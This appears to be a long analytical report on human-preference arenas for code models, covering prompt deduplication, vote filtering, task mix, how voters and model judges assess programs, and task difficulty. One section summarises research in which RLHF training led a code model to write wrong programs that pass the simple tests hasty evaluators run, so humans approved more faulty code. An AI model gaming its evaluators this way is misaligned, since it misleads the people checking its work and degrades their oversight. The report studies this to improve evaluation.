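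Any such rule needs a definition of a duplicate. Exact matching misses reworded prompts. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* instead converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two prompts as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.7. In data from 355,575 battles between May and December 2024, about 75% of each day's prompts had no match on any earlier day. Less than 1% matched a question in a popular benchmark, so a model that had memorised benchmark answers would gain little.

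The repeats had three main sources. Greetings made up 2.1% of the data. Well-known test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", became more common when a new model appeared. And many users put the same question to one pair of models after another. When Arena included repeats from the same day, the share of unique prompts was 65%, and 60% of the repeats came from the same user. (Arena also gives 65% as the share of prompts that it had seen before, but that does not fit its other figures.)

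Arena welcomes repeated prompts from the same user, because one person then applies the same standard to several pairs. But ten votes on a repeated prompt reflect one person's taste on one task, so they are weaker evidence about models in general than ten votes from ten people with different tasks. An arena can reasonably keep them if its confidence intervals account for this.

### What BigCodeArena's filter removed

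In five months, BigCodeArena collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 IP addresses, an average of up to 28 per address. For the ranking, Zhuo and colleagues kept only comparisons with at least two turns in which someone had run the code. That left 4,731 votes, about a third of the conversations. They filtered the votes to get better data, because a voter who has run both programs and asked for a change has seen more of what the models can do.

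The rule about turns explains only about 1,500 of the 9,400 conversations that dropped out, because 10.5% of conversations had a single turn. The paper uses the word "turn" inconsistently, but it equates an average of 2.06 turns with 4.12 messages, so a turn is probably one request and its answer. The other 7,900 conversations presumably dropped out because nobody ran the code, nobody voted, or the user was talking to just one model, which the platform also allows.

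The filter excludes several kinds of user:

- **People who were satisfied at once.** If one model's first program is clearly better, a user may vote and leave. The filter discards that vote, although it may be one of the clearest on the platform.
- **People who judged by reading.** An experienced programmer can sometimes spot a serious mistake without running anything.
- **People whose request produced nothing to run.** They may have wanted an explanation, a configuration file or one function for a larger project.

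It probably also gives the 15 volunteers more influence. Their instructions required two exchanges, while an ordinary visitor could stop after one, so a larger share of the volunteers' conversations would have passed.

Zhuo and colleagues' check on battles within one environment used only votes that had passed the filter, so it can't show whether the filter affects the rankings. They could test this by ranking the models on the discarded votes too.

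### What people ask for

The published figures give a partial picture of each platform's prompt mix.

| Platform | Categories | Published shares |
|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena | 11 topics | Website design 15.3%, games 12.1%, clones of existing products 11.6% |
| BigCodeArena | 6 topics | Web design 36.1%, problem solving 22.8%, games 16.0%, scientific computing 13.9%, creative coding 8.0%, diagrams 3.1% |
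| Code Arena | 7 overlapping categories | Reference-based design about 29%, simulations about 15.3% |
| Copilot Arena | 7 kinds of task | Algorithm design 18% |

These shares depend on how each team defined its categories. BigCodeArena's team first tried automatic clustering, but the topics had no clear boundaries. Four authors then read half of the prompts and settled on six topics, and a language model sorted the conversations into them.

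For Code Arena, Arena analysed more than 250,000 prompts from five months, after filtering. It clustered them automatically and then refined the groups until they were easy to understand, covered most requests, and were large enough to support rankings of their own. In June 2026, it published seven categories:

- **Reference-based design:** imitations of a known product or site, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows
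- **Brand, marketing and informational websites:** landing pages, portfolios, blogs and documentation
- **Data and analytics applications:** dashboards, admin panels and trackers
- **Consumer products and platforms:** shops, chat apps and booking sites
- **Gaming:** browser games with rules, scores or levels
- **Simulations:** physics demonstrations, financial calculators and other systems whose inputs the user can change
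- **Content creation and editing tools:** drawing programs, logo makers and diagram editors

A prompt can belong to several categories. A dashboard modelled on a well-known product, for example, counts as both "reference-based design" and "data and analytics". This makes comparisons with older figures risky. Much of the difference between the 29% for reference-based design and the earlier 11.6% for clones on WebDev Arena could come from the broader definition and the overlap.

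The mix of prompts also changes over time. Arena found that brand and information websites, data applications, and consumer products were gaining share, while games and simulations were losing it. The number of games may still be rising, because the platform is growing. Early users often asked for a single HTML page or a small component, but by mid-2026 people were asking for applications with many files. The platform's development probably contributed to this shift, since people are more likely to request a shop with a database once the models can build one.

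A change in the mix of prompts can move a model's score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles over games and 45% of the rest. If games fall from 40% of its battles to 20%, its overall win rate drops from 51% to 48%. Against an average opponent, that is a loss of about 21 rating points, the same as the gap between third and ninth place on Code Arena in November 2026. A model that collected most of its votes in an earlier month may have faced an easier or harder mix than a newcomer.

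### What visual arenas miss

Each Copilot Arena prompt is an unfinished file rather than a written request. One example from Chi and colleagues is a web page with a random-number function that breaks off mid-calculation. Another is a Java class for a hash map, a structure for looking up values, and its method for storing values is still empty. The files were in 103 programming languages. Half of the prompts had more than about 1,600 characters, and the longest 5% had more than 18,000.

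Copilot Arena's categories cover algorithm design, user interfaces, server-side code, data processing, machine learning, games and the handling of user input. Coding requests on Chatbot Arena contain less existing code than those on Copilot Arena. Only 40% include any, and in 2.6% the user asks the model to fill a gap in it. Chat users more often want an explanation or a command to run.

Copilot Arena's task figures exclude users who opted out of having their code stored. Those users' votes still count toward the ranking, so the figures describe only some of the work it is based on.

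On Code Arena, all seven of the user prompts that Arena published as examples ask a model to build or create something. None asks for a repair. A visitor to a website usually arrives without a codebase and wants to see a result within minutes, which suits some jobs much better than others. Arenas that show running apps therefore hardly sample:

- finding and fixing a fault in a large existing project
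- restructuring old code without changing what it does
- writing tests or reviewing another programmer's changes
- moving a live database to a new format
- making a slow program faster
- writing code for devices, operating systems or compilers
- configuring servers and networks

BigCodeArena comes closer to covering some of these jobs, because it also runs programs that only print text. But C++ accounts for 642 of its conversations, and Go, Rust and C for even fewer. The fullstack version of Code Arena adds server-side work, but the main problem remains because users are still building new systems rather than maintaining old ones.

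### Natural or curated prompts

An arena can count all the prompts its visitors submit. This takes little work, the prompts stay fresh, and each voter knows what their request was meant to achieve. The mix of prompts also follows demand without anyone having to predict it. The resulting score measures which model the site's visitors prefer for their own requests, and it applies to other people only to the extent that their requests are similar.

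Deduplication is easier to justify when the platform itself causes the repeated prompts, as happened on WebDev Arena, than when many people independently want the same thing. If a tenth of visitors need a booking form, removing most of those requests makes the remaining prompts less representative. Capping the number of repeats is a reasonable compromise, and the operator should publish the ranking both with and without the cap.

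Fixed quotas give each category a set share of the battles. They stop the most popular category from dominating and give small ones enough votes for a useful comparison, but they can be hard to fill. BigCodeArena collected only roughly 147 votes on diagrams, so equal quotas for its six topics would have limited the total to about 880 and meant discarding over 80% of its data. Recruiting people to request more diagrams could have helped fill the quota, but a smaller share of those requests would have come from people who needed a diagram.

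Reweighting keeps every vote and changes how much it counts. If a category makes up a share o of the battles and a share t of the use that interests the reader, each of its votes gets the weight

w = t / o

Take a company that mostly builds dashboards. It wants them to count for 60% of the score, but they make up only 15% of an arena's 10,000 battles. Each dashboard vote gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.15 = 4, and every other vote gets 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47. The ranking then rests heavily on 1,500 votes, so it is less certain. The number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision is

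n / Σ(t² / o) = 10,000 / (0.36/0.15 + 0.16/0.85) ≈ 3,900

The confidence intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide. That is worth accepting for a company with an unusual mix of work, since a precise ranking based on a different mix is of little use to it. But if nobody requested a kind of work, such as repairing old code, the arena has no battles about it to reweight.

Arena reweights votes to correct for how often it samples each model, but its policy mentions no similar correction for the prompt mix. Readers can make a similar adjustment by hand using its category leaderboards. Arena also developed Prompt-to-Leaderboard. According to the investment research site Contrary Research, this model is trained on past votes to predict which model people would prefer for a particular prompt. A company could apply it to its own requests, although the predictions would be weakest for kinds of work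 that are rare in the votes.

The remaining option is to curate the prompts. In *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called CodeArena, which is unrelated to Arena's Code Arena. They collected programming questions from the web, sorted them by category and drew 2,000 evenly across the categories. Four annotators picked 822 suitable ones and wrote new questions based on them. Four senior developers then judged whether each new question was valid and solvable, and the team kept the 397 on which at least three agreed.

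The resulting set of questions covers 40 kinds of task and 44 programming languages. Only 45 of the questions concern user interfaces, which dominate the visual arenas. Every model answers the same questions, so none benefits from being tested in a week when users happen to submit easier ones. Yang and colleagues also removed questions that overlapped with several existing benchmarks. They used a model instead of human voters to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

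Some evidence suggests that curating prompts makes rankings more stable. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses carefully constructed questions, were notably more robust. But MT-bench also used expert annotators, and Huang et al. think both features probably helped, so the comparison doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

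Curated prompts have drawbacks too. Like any static benchmark, they can leak into training data. They also go out of date, so a set written when users wanted single pages would not test most of what a 2026 model can do. If people vote on the results, they are judging programs they never asked for, as with WebDev Arena's samples.

Benchmark builders can also curate real requests. For an automated benchmark based on BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues selected 600 user prompts in proportion to how common each of the six topics was. This preserves the imbalance between topics. Diagrams would get about 19 prompts, too few to tell much about how well a model draws them. Selecting 100 prompts per topic would have allowed a fair comparison in each.

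Natural traffic with a cap on repeats seems the best basis for an overall ranking of web apps, provided the operator publishes each category's share so that others can reweight the votes. An arena needs curated tasks for maintenance and other work that visitors rarely bring. It could give both models the same faulty project and recruit voters who know the code well enough to tell whether the repair is sound.

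## What voters can judge with and without running the code

Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks a coding arena for a page where customers can book appointments. The first model's page has an elegant calendar, and when the owner books Tuesday at three, the slot turns grey and a confirmation slides in. The second model's page is a plain list of times with a button beside each one. The owner votes for the first. Unlike the second page, which saved bookings, the first kept them only in temporary memory, so reloading it would have erased the Tuesday appointment.

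One vote covers at least six qualities, and voters discover them in different ways.

| Quality | Reading the code | One short run | Prolonged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Some faults, if the reader is experienced and patient | Crashes, and faults in whatever the voter tries | Faults with rare inputs, lost data |
| Usability | Very little | Confusing buttons, slow responses | Small annoyances that add up |
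| Fit to the request | Missing features | Missing features that the voter looks for | Needs the user forgot to mention |
| Appearance | Very little | Nearly everything | Problems on other screens or with more data |
| Code quality | Most of it | Almost nothing | How hard the program is to change |
| Explanation | Whether it is clear | Whether it matches what the program does | Whether it helps with later changes |

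The lost booking is a correctness fault. Voters can easily miss it in a short run, although the check takes two seconds if they think of it. A programmer could also find it by reading the code, which contains no instruction to save anything. Reading the code is therefore still useful after running it, but few voters will open it once they have a working page.

### Judging code by reading it

Zhuo and colleagues built BigCodeArena on the premise that people often misjudge whether code is correct when they haven't run it. They cite three studies, the oldest a 1990 paper by Françoise Détienne and Elliot Soloway on how programmers understand programs. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide more recent figures in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. They showed developers pairs of Python programs and asked which was better in one respect. The researchers checked answers about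 correctness against automated tests, answers about efficiency against a count of processor instructions, and answers about security against a program that scans code for known weaknesses.

Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority view counted. A tie earned half a point. Liu and colleagues also report how much of each score came from ties, so readers can calculate how often the developers were right, undecided or wrong.

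| Quality | Pairs | Score | Right | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

Developers hardly ever preferred the vulnerable program. The security score was low because they saw no difference in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they did choose, they were right 87% of the time. An arena voter who saw no security difference would not necessarily vote for a tie, because the vote covers everything else too, but the vulnerability would play no part in the choice.

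These developers worked under much better conditions than arena voters. They knew which quality to look for and spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, compared with a median of seven seconds on Copilot Arena. Their notes also mention testing programs by hand, so the correctness score doesn't reflect reading alone. But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three qualities, and "very high" confidence was more common for security than for efficiency.

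Readers are better at judging some qualities that running a program can't show. For *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of patches (small changes that repair a program). Both patches in each pair fixed the same faulty program and passed all the available tests, so running them would not have told them apart. The developers agreed substantially on which patch was easier to review and almost perfectly on which was more faithful to the original code. They were acquaintances of the researchers and had similar backgrounds, so a more varied group would probably agree less.

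People also find it harder to agree when the question is broad. Liu and colleagues took two solutions to each of 309 programming tasks and asked three developers which one they would use, the same question Chatbot Arena voters answer. Only 145 pairs, fewer than half, ended up with non-conflicting preferences.

### What running the code adds

The most direct test would randomly assign voters to see or not see execution results (what a program does when run), using pairs in which one program has a known fault. If the voters who saw the results chose the program without the fault more often, that would show that seeing them improved their judgement.

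Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, came fairly close to this. They randomly divided 17 participants, mostly students, into two groups and gave them suggestions from a coding assistant to check. For one group, the editor continuously displayed the running program's values next to each line. The other group had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see intermediate values. Both groups could run the code, so the experiment tested how much the ease of running it matters.

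On each of two tasks, three of the nine participants without the display failed to judge the suggestions properly, compared with none of the eight who had it. The groups were so small that this could be chance. If the display had no effect, a gap that large would appear in about one experiment in five.

One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five suggestions were wrong, and three people accepted one that handled ties incorrectly. One of them had not run the code. The other two had run a single suggestion on the example they were given and had not noticed that two pairs were tied. One of these two also relied on a comment in the code that wrongly described ties as being resolved alphabetically. In the other task, three people ran out of time while still checking. One had lost track of which suggestions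 looked promising after repeatedly adding print statements and rerunning the code.

So running a program helps most when the voter tries an input that exposes the fault, and finding such an input is a skill in itself. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, had a language model find the inputs. Their tool, TiCoder, works in four steps:

1. The model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
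2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the user's answer, and repeats the process if necessary.

Their example is a function that should recognise lower-case letters joined by an underscore. The tool presents the string "aa_bb_cc", and the user decides whether it should count. If the user wanted exactly two groups of letters and says no, the tool discards the programs that accept three. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used this workflow were significantly more likely to judge the code correctly and reported less mental effort.

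An arena could adapt the idea, because with only two programs the most useful test is any on which they behave differently. For the salon, the platform might show the owner both pages after a booking and a reload, and let the owner decide which result is right. But the platform would then influence what voters pay attention to, and faults that its test writer didn't think of would still go unnoticed.

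Without such help, most voters on BigCodeArena look only briefly. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 5,557 recorded sessions with a running interface. Of these, 72.0% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. The average session on most types of web page included about six clicks, enough to make a booking and see the confirmation. Some users may have had several sessions with the same program, so the total time per vote could be longer.

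### When models learn to pass a quick check

If voters test only the obvious cases, a developer can raise a model's score by improving only those. An early experiment shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

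Wen and colleagues first watched how people check programs and found that their evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model by today's standards, whenever its program passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own tests and run the code, and earned more for correct judgements.

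After the model's training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. The students accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, whereas the original model's typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely more on testing.

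The reward simulated a hasty tester, so the model unsurprisingly learned to satisfy one. More worryingly, motivated people with ten minutes and a working program also tested hastily. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for passing all the tests, it misled people far less often.

The evidence is weak, since it comes from ten students and the rise in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The students also judged one program at a time. A voter in a battle can compare two programs, and a difference in their results may reveal a fault that the voter would miss in either one alone. This doesn't help when both models have learned to pass the same simple checks.

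### What BigCodeReward measured

Zhuo and colleagues used their 4,731 votes to build BigCodeReward, a benchmark for model judges, which are language models that pick the better of two programs in place of a person. Each judge receives all the user's requests from a conversation and the final answer from each model. It can answer that A is better, that B is better, or that they are tied, and "both bad" votes count as ties. A judge's accuracy is the share of votes on which it agrees with the voter.

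Fifteen judges went through the votes twice, first with only the code and then also with the execution results (printed text, error messages and screenshots).

| Model judge | Code only | With execution results | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | +7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | +5.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% | 46.2% | +2.0 |
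| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | −10.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, by an average of 5.3 points. The two that got worse were both versions of InternVL3. The larger one's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 42.9% on web design but rose from 50.7% to 54.5% on problem solving, where programs mostly print text. The model therefore probably had difficulty with the screenshots.

Among the 13 judges that improved, the average gain was 13.7 points for diagrams, 6.9 for scientific computing, 6.8 for problem solving, 5.4 for games, 3.4 for web design and 2.9 for creative coding. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains as large for games and smaller for problem solving, which does not match their figures. It makes sense that diagrams gained the most, because it is hard to picture a diagram from the code that draws it. But the diagram figure is less certain than the others because so few votes concerned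 diagrams.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that most judges become substantially more reliable when they can see execution results. That conclusion depends on the votes being right, which the benchmark can't establish. The voters had seen the programs run before they voted, so a judge given the same results has more of the information they used and should predict their votes better, whether or not they voted well.

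With the salon pages, a judge's accuracy could rise while its judgement gets worse. A judge that reads only the code might detect that the elegant page never saves a booking and choose the plain one. BigCodeReward would count this as an error because the owner voted for the elegant page. If given screenshots, the judge might choose the elegant page because of its calendar, and its accuracy would go up.

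The judge's instructions also differed between the two rounds. Those for the code-only round focused on code quality, structure and theoretical correctness, while those for the other round added the program's output and visual appearance. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking the judge a question closer to the one the voters had answered.

### WebDevJudge and the value of a checklist

A second benchmark, *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), partly checks that gain and offers evidence on whether the original votes were sound. Li, Zheng and colleagues started with 10,501 battles from WebDev Arena, removed unclear requests and programs that failed to run or produced a blank page, and ended up with 654 pairs of working web apps. Experts then judged every pair again, and their judgments replaced the users' votes.

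Before doing so, they asked two experts to judge 100 pairs without any written criteria. The experts gave the same answer as each other 65.0% of the time, and the same answer as the original voter only 53.0% of the time. Li and colleagues responded by introducing a rubric tree, a checklist for each request with three main branches:

- **Intention:** whether the app does what the user asked for
- **Static quality:** whether the page's content and layout are right before anyone touches it
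- **Dynamic behaviour:** whether it responds correctly when someone uses it

Each branch divides into smaller points and ends in yes-or-no questions, whose answers combine into an overall result. The questions in a rubric for the salon might be whether the page shows the opening hours, whether a customer can choose a time, and whether a booked slot is still taken after a reload. Writing rubrics by hand is slow, so Li and colleagues had a language model write most of them. In a trial on 50 pairs, annotators agreed 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics and 90.0% with generated ones.

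| Who was compared | Agreement | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with original voter, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.9% |
| Expert with expert, no rubric | 65.0% | 90.0% |
| Expert with expert, with rubric | 89.7% | 94.0% |

The last column shows that when both experts named a winner, they chose the same one 90% of the time even without a rubric. The rubric raised this by only four percentage points. It mostly helped experts agree on when two apps were close enough to call a tie. Many of the mismatches between experts and voters also involved ties rather than opposite choices. Still, when both an expert and the original voter named a winner, they chose different ones in about 22% of cases.

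High agreement shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but the standard could still be wrong. If a rubric for the salon page didn't check what happens after a reload, two experts could agree perfectly and both prefer the page that loses bookings. A rubric also replaces the user's priorities with a list that somebody else considers reasonable. Rubrics are therefore better suited to a benchmark for judging whether apps meet a request than to an arena meant to find out what users like.

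BigCodeArena's votes held up better than WebDev Arena's. Zhuo and colleagues had two experienced programmers judge 470 of its conversations again without seeing the original votes. The programmers had up to ten minutes for each conversation and had to run all the code. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83.2%). One likely reason for the better result is that BigCodeArena had already filtered out conversations in which nobody ran the code. Some votes also came from the project's own volunteers.

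Li and colleagues also tested model judges with and without screenshots. Four of the judges had appeared in BigCodeReward too, so readers can compare how much these judges gained from seeing web pages in each benchmark.

| Model judge | Gain on BigCodeReward's web design votes | Gain on WebDevJudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3 points | 1.2 points |
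| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 points | 1.1 points |

On WebDevJudge, a gain of one point amounts to six or seven pairs out of 654. The gain may be so small for several reasons. Li and colleagues had already removed the apps that didn't work, and failure is the most important thing that execution reveals. Their judges saw only a screenshot of the opening page, without the error messages that BigCodeReward supplies. The judges were also measured against experts who used a checklist and may have given less weight to looks than users do. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which reason matters most, but the small gain on WebDevJudge is a reason not to treat BigCodeReward's gain as the value of execution in general.

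A smaller test by the same team separates reading the code from using the app more clearly. Each of its 502 cases pairs a web app with a task that a user may or may not be able to complete in it. DeepSeek-V3, which saw only the code, recognised 93.5% of the possible tasks. But about 30% of the tasks it called possible were not, because code that looks relevant doesn't always work. For UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that operated the apps with clicks and key presses, that figure was about 18%. However, it missed almost 30% of the possible tasks, often because it couldn't find its way around the page. Human voters may well make both kinds of mistake, giving credit for a feature they have only seen in the code or marking an app down for a feature they failed to find.

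### Preference and productivity

Even a voter who judges a single program well may not choose the model that would help most over a day's work. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' preferences with their productivity in a study of 243 participants, most of them students. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many short tasks as they could, with help from one model or from none. Of those with a model, some received suggestions as they typed and others used a chat window. Those without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task.

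| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% |

CodeLlama-34b saved almost as much time as GPT-3.5, but programmers accepted its suggestions least often and rated it the least helpful of the three models. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat answers also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others'. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to remain in the code a minute later.

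Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correspond to their productivity, but their evidence comes largely from one model, CodeLlama-34b. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures, and neither CodeLlama-34b's time saving nor its lower acceptance rate compared with CodeLlama-7b was statistically significant. Each participant also used only one model, so nobody chose between two programs as arena voters do. The models are now several generations old. The study's design is still useful, because measuring how long people take with each model can reveal a benefit they didn't notice.

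### Surface appeal and hidden defects

A hidden fault distorts a ranking more when fewer voters notice it. Suppose that one model always writes elegant pages that lose data when reloaded, and another always writes plain pages that keep it. Voters who miss the fault choose the elegant page 60% of the time, and voters who notice it always choose the plain one. The plain model then ranks higher once more than one voter in six notices the fault. If 10% of voters notice it by reloading the page, the elegant page wins 54% of battles and its model ranks 28 points ahead. If half of them do, the elegant page wins only 30% and its model ranks 147 points behind.

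Few voters are likely to notice a security fault. The developers in Liu and colleagues' study saw no difference in most of the security pairs, even though they were looking for one and could read the code. A voter who uses only the finished app has much less information. The salon's page might let any visitor download the full customer list by typing the right address, and a voter could use it for an hour without finding out. This matters more now that Code Arena's apps can include accounts and databases, because they can expose stored data that a simpler page wouldn't have.

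Maintainability is hard to judge because voters can see whether code is divided into sensible parts, but they don't return to the arena six months later to report how difficult it was to add a feature. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a reanalysis of BigCodeArena's votes, argues that voters' preferences depend on readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface design in ways that execution doesn't fully capture. The argument starts from the fact that the models are hard to tell apart even when voters can run the code. The explanation is reasonable, but the models would also be hard to tell apart if they were about equally good.

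Researchers can measure the effect of style alone by comparing programs that do the same thing. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) prepared such variants and ran them alongside the originals to check that they behaved alike. The error output differed for about 14% of the snippets. A manual review traced these differences to random test values and minor formatting, not to faults in the code, so the study kept all the snippets. In such pairs, a consistent preference must come from how the code is written.

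Comments are a element of style that can hide faults. Liu and colleagues trained two small models to judge code without comments, then tested them on programs with comments. Accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that reassuring comments make faulty code look better than it is. They tested this only on models, but the participant in Ferdowsi and colleagues' study who trusted the comment about ties made the same mistake.

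The evidence on length is mixed. Samia Kabir and others compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with those on Stack Overflow, and Wen and colleagues cite this work as a sign that people approve flawed answers because they are wordy. But in Mozannar and colleagues' study, programmers complained about long answers, and some asked the chat models to leave out explanations. People trying to finish a task may have less patience for text than people only comparing answers.

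An arena could measure both effects directly by hiding the comments and explanations in a random half of battles and checking whether any model's win rate changes. If a model wins noticeably more often with its comments visible, they may be helping voters understand the code, or they may be persuading voters to accept faults. Automated tests on the same programs would help distinguish these two cases. If the extra wins come mostly from programs that fail the tests, the comments are misleading voters.

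## Handling tasks of uneven difficulty

Almost any current model can make a page with a heading, a photo and a contact form. When two models get that request, both pages work and the voter picks the better-looking one. If the request is for a spreadsheet that several people can edit at once, both programs may fail, and the voter clicks "both bad" or picks the better-looking one. Votes separate models by capability only on requests in between, which one model can handle and the other can't. Those requests vary with the pair of models and get harder as models improve.

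A Bradley–Terry score averages over all these requests, so a model's rank depends on how many of each kind the arena receives.

### How the share of hard tasks decides the order

Suppose that model B wins 55% of easy tasks because its pages look better, and model A wins 80% of hard tasks because its programs work. Ignoring ties, A's overall results are:

| Share of hard tasks | A's overall win rate | A's lead over B |
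|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 80% = 48.5% | −10 points |
| 1 in 7 | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 80% = 55.5% | +38 points |

A ranks second in the first case and first in the last, although neither model has changed. The order flips when more than one task in seven is hard, because A is 30 percentage points above an even result on hard tasks and 5 below it on easy ones, so each hard task offsets six easy ones.

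If easy and hard tasks were scored separately, B would lead by 35 points on easy tasks and A would lead by 241 on hard ones. Someone who had only hard tasks but relied on the ranking based on 10% hard tasks would choose B, which loses four out of five battles on hard tasks. Tasks that both models fail don't change the order, but they shrink the gap. If they made up a fifth of all battles and all ended in ties, A's 38-point lead would fall to 31.

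A similar reversal occurred on Arena's text platform. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares scores on general prompts with scores on expert prompts, which a language model labelled as the kind a specialist would ask. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 on general prompts and 105 points ahead on expert ones. This raises Opus's predicted win rate against Grok from 49% to 65%. These were chat prompts, so they don't show how large the effect is when people compare running programs.

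### Rankings by category, language and environment

Coding arenas mostly publish breakdowns by kind of task, such as the one that showed Gemini 2.0 Flash was weak at games on WebDev Arena. Arena also compared results across types of game and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's win rate was fairly steady, apart from a dip in clicker games, while the win rates of Gemini 2.0 and o3-mini fluctuated.

Code Arena's category rankings show similar differences among newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking ranked high in all seven categories. GPT-5.5 High was especially strong in games and simulations, and Meta's Muse-Spark in brand websites, consumer products and imitations of existing designs. Arena compared the models by rank, which can exaggerate small differences in score.

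On BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues found that o3-mini and o1-mini had the highest win rates in Python, Java and C++, while Gemini 2.0 Pro came first in Rust. The two Qwen2.5 models did reasonably well in some web frameworks but poorly in PyGame, Vue and Mermaid. Some of these win rates may rest on as few as three conversations, the minimum for including a model in a category. An average model has a one-in-eight chance of winning three battles out of three. The win rates also don't adjust for the strength of the opponents.

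In a more systematic comparison, Chi and colleagues divided the Copilot Arena votes into two parts in four different ways. For each split, they counted how many of the 45 model pairs had win rates that differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two parts.

| Parts compared | Pairs with a large difference |
|---|---|
| Front-end and back-end work, and algorithm design | 14 (31%) |
| Longest and shortest fifths of the surrounding code | 8 (18%) |
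| Filling a gap, and continuing from the end | 7 (16%) |
| Other programming languages, and Python | 3 (7%) |

Chance accounts for some of these differences. Copilot Arena had about 258 votes per pair, so a fifth of them is about 52. Two samples of that size would differ by more than 16.6 points about 9% of the time even if code length made no difference. That would produce about four of the eight large differences for length. Algorithm design made up 18% of the data, so chance probably explains a similar number of the 14 differences between kinds of work, but not most of them.

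Chi and colleagues suspect that some models were trained too much on competition-style algorithm problems. Their result for programming languages seems to conflict with BigCodeArena's, but they grouped all languages other than Python together, which could hide a model's strength in Rust.

### Kind of task and difficulty

None of these breakdowns measures difficulty directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have ranked low for games because games are hard to program, or because it was bad at games in particular. In the first case, it should also do badly on a complicated booking site but well on noughts and crosses. In the second, it should do badly even on simple games. A single ranking for games can't distinguish the two because it combines noughts and crosses with 3D racing.

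Of Copilot Arena's measures, the length of the surrounding code comes closest to measuring difficulty, but a gap in a long file can be easy to fill. For Code Arena, Arena lists two breakdowns as future work: by the complexity of the interaction and by whether the program runs.

A task's difficulty label has to come from something other than the battle being scored. If a task were called hard whenever one of the programs in the battle failed, many of a model's worst results would be labelled "hard" and its successes "easy", even if all the tasks were equally difficult.

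With a static benchmark, researchers can estimate a question's difficulty from the results of many models. *EIP* (2026), a method for ranking models on questions of unequal difficulty, raises a question's difficulty score when models get it wrong and gives a model credit for each correct answer. The researchers applied it to 30 models and 35,550 questions. This method can't be used directly in an arena, since most prompts appear in one battle between two models and have no answer key. But the arena's operators could run a sample of prompts on a fixed group of other models and record how many produce a working program. This would take computing time but no votes.

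### What tie rates reveal

Tie rates are an ambiguous measure of task difficulty because they can count "both bad" votes together with ties between two good programs. Arena took the lower tie rate on WebDev Arena (26%, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena) as a sign that web apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers, but the 26% includes 18% "both bad" votes.

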